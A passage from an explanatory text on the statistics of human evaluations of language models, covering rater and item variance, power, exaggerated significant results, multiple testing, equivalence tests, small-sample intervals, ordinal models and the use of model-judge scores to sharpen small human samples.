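The breakdowns by type of person are weaker still. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues report that choices in Experiment D depended on education, with a chi-square of 81.5. Their table has only ten choices by people with just a high-school education, nine of them for the admission of ignorance. Each person made five choices, so these ten came from two people. The 44 choices by people who had been to graduate school came from about nine people and account for two thirds of the chi-square. The table also adds up to 404 choices, although the experiment had 400.

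This chi-square would still look significant after division by 5, but the calculation is unreliable for such small groups. Two people cannot show how everyone with a high-school education would choose. For the difference between men and women in the same experiment, the paper reports a p-value of 0.006. With a design effect of 3, the p-value would be about 0.11.

### More items or more raters per item

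A study with the budget for a fixed number of ratings can have one rating on each of many items or many ratings on each of a few. Researchers who have studied this choice give opposite advice.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one rater per item. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators for each document. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings. For each study design, they measured how often a second study ranked the systems the same way wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings per translation on half as many documents.

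In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) conclude that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. They found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items. They also simulated one model that responded just as people do and another that deviated slightly.

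The two groups were measuring different things. Riley and colleagues wanted the order of the systems, which depends on averages over all documents. Homan and colleagues wanted to know which model comes closer to human ratings on each item, so they needed a good estimate of what people think about that item. The 300 votes on advice questions show the conflict, with 60 raters and the original components throughout:

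| Items | Votes per item | Margin for A's overall share | Standard error for one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | ±13.6 points | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 10 | ±9.4 points | 15.8 points |
| 60 | 5 | ±8.0 points | 22.4 points |
| 100 | 3 | ±7.4 points | 28.9 points |
| 300 | 1 | ±6.7 points | 50.0 points |

The bottom row is best for finding a winner, since its margin is slightly better than even an unlimited panel would give with 30 questions. But the top row is best for finding out whether people disagree about a particular question, because the bottom row has only one vote per question.

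Too few raters per question can make the wrong model look better. Suppose 60% of people consider an answer about banning cars fair, and one model predicts 60% while another predicts 70%. If the researchers ask one person, the observed share is either 100% or 0%, so the correct model is off by 48 points on average and the other by 46. Adding more questions of this kind, with one rater each, makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 100 raters per question, the average errors are about 4 and 10 points, and the correct model looks better. The problem comes partly from using absolute error, since squared error would favour the correct model on average even with one rater.

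Korn and Welty (2026) draw the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They describe simulations based on several collections of ratings, with 100 to 50,000 items and one to 500 raters per item. More items generally helped to match the majority's verdict, while more raters per item helped to capture the range of opinion. Capturing that range often took more than ten raters per item, but about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between items and raters.

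There is also evidence for the first aim from non-experts. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had online workers judge computer-written summaries of news articles. On a fixed budget, having several people judge the same summary made the comparison between systems less reliable than having them judge different summaries. Individual raters agreed poorly about coherence (alpha was 0.22), but when the researchers repeatedly split the study into halves with different people and articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96.

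New questions also take work, because somebody has to collect them and, for factual questions, check every answer. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise for studies in which suitable material is scarce. Researchers can split 30 people into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items. Each person does the same amount of work as if everyone had the same 15 items, but the study covers 45. Researchers who want both to pick a winner and to see how people disagree could spread most of their votes over many questions and collect 30 or more votes on a few contested ones.

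### How many different people

The number of raters per item does not determine how many people took part. Steen and Markert point out that 100 summaries with three judgements each could come from three people who judged every summary or from 300 people who judged one each.

With the invented study's components, three votes on each of 100 questions give a margin of ±7.4 points if 60 people cast five votes each. The margin is ±18.9 points if three people judge all 100 questions, because the rater component is then divided by three instead of 60.

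Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 articles and three judgements per summary. A standard test that treats judgements as independent should find a false difference in 5% of such studies. It found one in about 40% of studies with three annotators in total, and in about 8% of those with 60. For their own analysis, they used a mixed-effects model with random slopes, which allows annotators to differ both in strictness and in which system they prefer.

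The simulations behind the advice to use more raters per item originally left this out too, drawing new ratings for each item as if nobody had judged more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected this in May 2026, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by tracking who gave each rating. They compared an artificial model that matched human raters with one that had 30% of its responses altered at random.

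For online comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to tell the models apart by majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations in DICES, the number needed to compare the models by average error stayed at 1,000, but the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, so those ratings would cover only ten conversations. When the altered share was 20%, the models' accuracy against the majority verdict did not differ significantly even with 50,000 ratings.

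Pandita and colleagues conclude that people who build evaluation datasets should consider collecting more ratings per item. In the DICES simulation, the same raters judge every conversation, so each extra rating per item also adds a person. Part of the benefit there probably comes from having more people in total. For the toxicity comments, where new batches bring new people, one rating per comment was still best for comparing models by majority verdict.

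An uneven workload also reduces the benefit of a large panel. Many online studies let people judge as many items as they like. If five of the 60 raters in the invented study cast half of the votes, the margin for 30 advice questions would grow from ±9.4 to about ±11.2 points. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares for this reason, although only one of their two language pairs supported the recommendation. In the other, studies with uneven workloads were more stable, which they attribute to raters who disagreed about individual documents but agreed about the systems overall.

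Readers can't check any of this unless the researchers report who judged what. Steen and Markert looked at 95 human evaluations of summaries, published between 2017 and 2019, and found that only 26 fully described their design.

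## What a small sample can and cannot detect

In the invented study, system A's share of the votes on advice questions has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, after allowing for differences between raters and between questions. The 95% margin is 9.4 points, so the result is statistically significant only if A wins at least 59.4% of the votes or at most 40.6%. A's true share is the share it would win with unlimited raters and unlimited questions of the same kind. If that share is 57%, most repetitions of the study will fail to show that A is ahead.

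### Power

Power is the probability that a study finds a real difference of a given size statistically significant. If A's true share were exactly 59.4%, about half of all repetitions would land above that figure and half below, so the power would be 50%. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The true share then has to lie far enough above the threshold that four in five results clear it, which takes another 0.84 standard errors:

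1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 4.8 = 13.4 points.

The study therefore has an 80% chance of detecting A's lead only if A's true share of the votes is about 63%. With unlimited raters and the same 30 questions, the required share would still be 60%. To have the same chance of detecting a true share of 55%, the researchers would need about 215 advice questions and 430 raters, if each rater still cast five votes.

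Published formulas often assume independent votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of votes needed for 90% power as about

2.63 / (true share − 0.5)²,

which is 1,052 votes for a true share of 55%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did this kind of calculation in advance. That 2026 study of whether model judges favour their own medical answers needed about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65%, and used at least 200. The invented study would need about 313 votes for the same purpose, because its design effect is 2.75.

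Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the true share before choosing the size of the main study. In one example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the formula gives 731 votes for the main study. But the 95% confidence interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%. The main study would need only 66 votes if the true share is 70%, and no number of votes would be enough if it is 50%. It is safer to decide what lead would matter in practice and calculate the sample size needed to detect it.

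Comparing two question types is harder than comparing two systems. Suppose the researchers want to know whether A's lead is larger on advice questions than on factual ones. The same 60 people vote on both types, so a rater's general leaning towards A cancels out in the difference. The item and residual contributions do not cancel. They total 0.001875 for each question type and 0.00375 for the difference, giving a standard error of 6.1 points. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 17 points, for example 67% on advice questions and 50% on factual ones. If raters' leanings on the two types are unrelated, the gap has to be 19 points.

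Researchers can easily mistake a difference in significance for a difference between question types. If A wins 60% of the votes on advice questions and 54% on factual ones, only the first result is significant, but this doesn't show that A is better only at advice. The six-point gap has a margin of error of ±12 points, so A's lead may well be the same on both.

### Three workers and a hundred items

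Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, looked at human ratings in papers from a 2019 conference on language processing. They found 117 comparisons between a new system and the best existing one. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and in 57% each item received three ratings, often from the same three people throughout.

Card and colleagues used simulations to find out what differences a small study can detect. From several large collections of ratings, they estimated how much raters vary in strictness and in their preference between systems, and how much items vary. They then generated artificial studies with a known difference between two systems and counted how often a significance test found it. With the variation typical of most of the collections, studies with three raters and 100 items detected the difference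 less than 80% of the time unless it was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, such as 3.2 against 4.0. Even when raters and items varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on the five-point scale) took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

They recommend more workers per item in particular, which in a study where three people rate everything also means more people in total.

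Researchers can run such simulations for their own designs, using guesses for the variance components. In *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) released free software for this and reported that many evaluations of language systems are still too small. A simulation that treats every rating as independent will overestimate power.

### Why significant results exaggerate

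Low power also inflates the leads that reach significance. If A's true share is 55%, five points above an even split, the power is about 18%. A result in A's favour is significant only if the observed lead is at least 9.4 points, nearly twice the true one, and the average lead among significant results is 12 points.

| A's true share | Power | Average share in significant results for A | Significant results that favour B |
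|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 7% | 61% | 12% |
| 55% | 18% | 62% | 0.7% |
| 58% | 39% | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 55% | 63% | under 0.1% |
| 65% | 88% | 66% | under 0.1% |

A reader who sees a significant 62% therefore learns little about the size of the lead, because significant results average about 62% whether the true share is 52% or 60%. The vote itself is unbiased, and the average over all repetitions would be 55%. The exaggeration arises when researchers publish or highlight only the significant results.

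Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is 2.4 for a true share of 55%, but only 1.12 at 80% power. They say exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and results in the wrong direction become a problem when power is below 10%.

In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But the sample was too small for the likely effect, since other research on the sex ratio at birth had mostly found differences of one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance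 of being in the wrong direction.

The calculation depends on a guess about the true effect, which Gelman and Carlin want researchers to base on information from outside the study. A sceptic can always guess low and conclude that the result is exaggerated. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that other figures are more useful, including the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would have been significant. Calculating it requires no guess about the true effect, and in the invented study it is 9.4 points.

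The same paper also recommends adjusting estimates for selection. Suppose a journal would have published the study only if A had won significantly, and the published share is 62%. If the true share were about 55%, the publishable results would average 62%, so the adjusted estimate is about 55%. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is a better basis for planning the next study than 62%.

### Counting the tests

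If the researchers compare the two systems' scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity on each of the three question types, they make nine tests. When there is no real difference, each has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

If researchers repeat the nine tests in three subgroups of raters, such as three age bands, they run 27 tests. The chance of at least one false positive rises to 75%, and the average number of false positives is 1.35. With groups as small as those on most panels, the researchers could then report that people over 55 find system B clearer on contested questions, and they couldn't tell that the result was luck.

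The tests are not really independent. If a halo effect makes the three criteria measure one overall impression, the nine tests are effectively three, and the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. But a false positive for clarity then usually comes with false positives for accuracy and completeness, and the three together look more convincing than one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With nine tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0056 instead of 0.05. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but makes real differences harder to find. A difference that one test would detect with 80% power has only about 51% power after the correction. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives an example from a programme for premature babies at eight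 sites, where the effect was significant at seven sites before the correction and at five after it.

### Preregistration and partial pooling

Researchers who preregister a study publish their planned analysis before they collect data. In the invented study, they might name the overall vote on advice questions as the main test and call everything else exploratory. The main test keeps its 5% error rate, and readers know to treat a surprising result from one subgroup as exploratory. Preregistering all 27 tests doesn't make a false positive among them less likely, but it lets readers count the tests, which they can't do when a paper mentions only the three that gave significant results.

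Gelman and colleagues prefer partial pooling, which changes the estimates instead of the threshold. It moves each group's result towards the average of all groups, and moves it further when the group's own result is less certain. In the simplest version, a group keeps this fraction of its distance from the average:

variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error).

Suppose A wins 64% of the votes on advice questions, 52% on factual questions and 49% on contested ones, for an average of 55%. If the true shares for different question types typically vary by about four points, and the sampling variance is 23, pooling keeps 16 / (16 + 23) = 0.41 of each type's distance from the average. The estimates become 59%, 54% and 53%. The 64% for advice was probably partly luck, and pooling lowers it by about as much as luck would be expected to have raised it.

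They argue that two treatments hardly ever have exactly the same effect, so the error to worry about is getting the direction of the difference wrong, or its size badly wrong. That seems right for two chatbots from different companies, but it is less clear for two versions of one chatbot, which might be nearly identical on some types of question.

Partial pooling is difficult in a small study because the researchers have to know how much the true shares vary between groups. Three question types are far too few to estimate that variation, so they would have to assume a figure or take one from earlier studies. Pooling also assumes that nobody knows beforehand which groups will differ. In the earlier example, it would be a mistake to pull the advisers' 70% and the laypeople's 35% towards a common average, because the study's purpose was to compare them.

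*Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements, relies on both remedies. It preregistered its analyses and made no correction for the number of tests, on the grounds that its statistical model pools results across participants and across the conclusions they read. But this pooling does not by itself pull the comparisons between groups closer together, which is what protects against false positives in the argument by Gelman and colleagues.

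### "No significant difference"

If A wins 51% of the votes on factual questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 60%. A true share of 58% would fit this result, so the researchers can't conclude that the systems are equally good at facts. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimate that 76% to 85% of those that discussed a nonsignificant result misinterpreted it as showing no effect.

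*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of Chinese texts that sound machine-written, had two rounds of human comparisons, with 24 and 16 judgements. The paper acknowledges that these rounds could detect only preferences of 85% or more, and that failing to detect a preference does not mean there was none.

To show that two systems are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe the usual procedure:

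1. State the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a larger difference in one direction.
3. Test whether they rule out a larger difference in the other direction.

If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the systems are equivalent within that margin. The same rule can be applied by checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

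The 90% interval for A's 51% runs from 43% to 59%. If the researchers consider anything between 45% and 55% a practical tie, the result is inconclusive. No result could have established a tie, because the interval is nearly 16 points wide and the range for a tie is only ten. If that range were 40% to 60%, the 51% would count as a tie. But even if the systems were exactly equal, the study would have only about a one in three chance of showing a tie within the wider range, since A's share would have to fall between 48% and 52%. The study would need about 235 questions and 470 raters for an 80% chance of establishing a tie within five points of 50%.

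Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the votes, or they will be tempted to pick one that fits the results. There is no general rule for choosing it. Tomek and colleagues explain that in drug regulation, a generic medicine counts as equivalent if the interval for the ratio of its level in the body to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A company considering a cheaper chatbot could ask how many users would have to prefer the old one for the company to keep paying for it.

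### When nobody finds a serious error

Suppose a fact-checker finds no serious error in system A's 30 advice answers. If A makes such errors in a share p of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance is approximately

3 / n.

If a study finds no errors in n answers, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/n. With 30 answers, that is 10% (9.5% without the approximation), so a system that gives dangerous advice to one user in eleven could still produce 30 answers without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes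 about 3,000.

Each of the 30 answers has to come from a different question. Having ten raters read each answer makes it more likely that someone notices an error, but the sample size is still 30.

The person checking the answers can also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report with no harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a checker catches only 40% of serious errors and finds none in 30 answers, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors rises from 9.5% to 24%.

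One confirmed error proves that the system can make such errors, however small the study. The specialist who reviewed a chatbot's 200 answers about weight-loss surgery found one that could have endangered a patient. The true rate of such answers could still be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Asking a few dozen questions is therefore a reasonable way to look for problems, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

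### Intervals for small samples

The standard formula for a confidence interval is unreliable when a small study finds one error or none. With 30 good answers out of 30, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 29 out of 30, it runs from 90% to 103%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the values. With few values, the approximation can be poor. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for systems with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

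They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For x successes in n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is

(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x) / n + 0.96).

The centre of the interval is the success rate after adding about two successes and two failures to the data, which keeps the centre away from 0% and 100%. For 30 successes out of 30, the interval runs from 89% to 100%.

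A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each success rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally probable at first, 30 out of 30 gives an interval from 89% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested this prior on simulated systems that were mostly very good or very bad, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones. This is a response to the common objection that the choice of prior is arbitrary.

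The choice of interval matters more at some true rates than at others. With 30 independent answers and a true rate of 50%, the standard interval contains the true rate 96% of the time. With a true rate of 95%, this falls to 78%, mainly because a perfect score produces an interval with no width. A study should therefore use the better intervals for rates of serious errors, but they hardly change the result for preference votes near an even split.

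Formulas that assume independent values don't correct for repeated votes by the same people on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions, such as several about one text, where results within each group were similar. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. A rougher fix is to use the effective number of votes in the Wilson formula. For 58% of 109 effective votes, this gives an interval of 49% to 67%, the same as the earlier calculation.

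### Scores that only have an order

Averaging scores from 1 to 5 treats the steps between them as equal, but raters may not use the scale that way. A rater may give a 4 to any decent answer and reserve the 5 for the one or two she would show to a friend.

Ordinal models use only the order of the scores. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) explains one such model, ordered probit. This model assumes that raters place their impressions of quality on a continuous hidden scale, and that impressions of a system's answers follow a bell curve. Four thresholds cut the scale into five sections, one for each score. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the sections can have different widths. A better system shifts the whole curve upwards.

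Suppose the thresholds are at −2, −1.2, −0.4 and 1, and impressions of system B's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. B gets a 5 for 16% of its answers, a 4 for 50%, and a 3 or lower for 34%. If impressions of system A's answers average 0.5, A gets a 5 for 31%, a 4 for 51%, and a 3 or lower for 18%. The share of 4s hardly changes, although A is clearly better, because the section for a 4 is the widest. In the model, a single shift of half a standard deviation explains the changes at both ends.

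Howcroft and Rieser simulated 100 comparisons of two systems for each of many study designs, with each participant rating 25 items. Ordinal models detected the difference more often than linear models, which treat the steps of the rating scale as equal. An ordinal model with 50 items had about as much power as a linear one with 100. Card and colleagues had simulated workers who each rated every item, and had used a less accurate method for calculating p-values.

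The gain from the ordinal analysis may be smaller in practice, because the simulated scores came from an ordinal model and so matched the analysis's assumptions exactly. With 100 simulations per design, each estimate of power is also uncertain by up to ten percentage points. Still, changing the analysis requires no extra reading, while doubling the number of items doubles the reading. The problem does not arise for preference votes, since a vote has only two values.

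### Adding scores from a model judge

A language model can score thousands of answers in the time a panel takes to score a few dozen. If researchers replace people with the model, its biases carry over into their results, but they can also use its scores to make estimates from a small human sample more precise.

The researchers have the judge score every answer and have people rate a random sample of them. They then calculate

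judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the rated answers.

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 4.2. People also rated 100 of those answers, and on these the judge's average is 4.1 and the human average is 3.7. The judge's scores are 0.4 points too high on average, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 3.8. The human ratings alone would have given 3.7, but the judge's scores show that the 100 rated answers were slightly worse than the rest.

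Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings this saves. If the human and model scores correlate at r and the judge scores very many answers, the variance of the estimate falls to a share of

1 − r²

of what the human ratings alone would give. With r = 0.7, that is 0.51, so the variance roughly halves and 100 human ratings are worth almost 200. With 1,000 judged answers instead of an unlimited number, they are worth about 180.

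This assumes that the researchers first rescale the judge's scores to predict the human ones as well as possible. With the plain gap above, and human and model scores that are equally spread out, the share is 2 × (1 − r), or 0.6 for r = 0.7. Below a correlation of 0.5, the plain version is less precise than ignoring the judge. Kim's examples also look more favourable than they would at a correlation of 0.7, because Kim quotes r² instead of r. In one, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model scores give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone, but that requires a correlation of 0.84. At 0.7, matching that precision with 2,000 model scores requires 107 human ratings.

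In the invented study, the judge could vote on 1,000 more advice questions. If its votes correlated at 0.7 with the panel's vote shares on the original 30, the standard error for A's share would fall from 4.8 to about 3.7 points, and the study would have 80% power at a true share of about 60% instead of 63%. The variance would fall by less than half because the judge's votes do not show whether these 60 people are typical. The correlation is also uncertain, since an estimate of 0.7 from 30 questions is consistent with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.85.

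People have to rate a random sample of the answers, or one chosen with known probabilities. If they rate only the answers that look difficult, the gap may be quite different on the rest. Kim suggests having people rate a larger share of the answers to question types where the judge predicts human ratings badly. In the simulations, this reduced the number of human ratings needed by up to 13%, but by barely 2% when the judge's performance differed only moderately between types.

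The method takes the human ratings as the standard, so it estimates how people would have rated all the answers, including any mistakes they would have made. Suppose system A's explanation falsely claims that cold turns the starch in bread to sugar. The judge gives it a 2 for accuracy because of this error, but the raters believe the claim and give it a 5. The correction treats the three-point difference as the judge's mistake and raises A's estimated accuracy.
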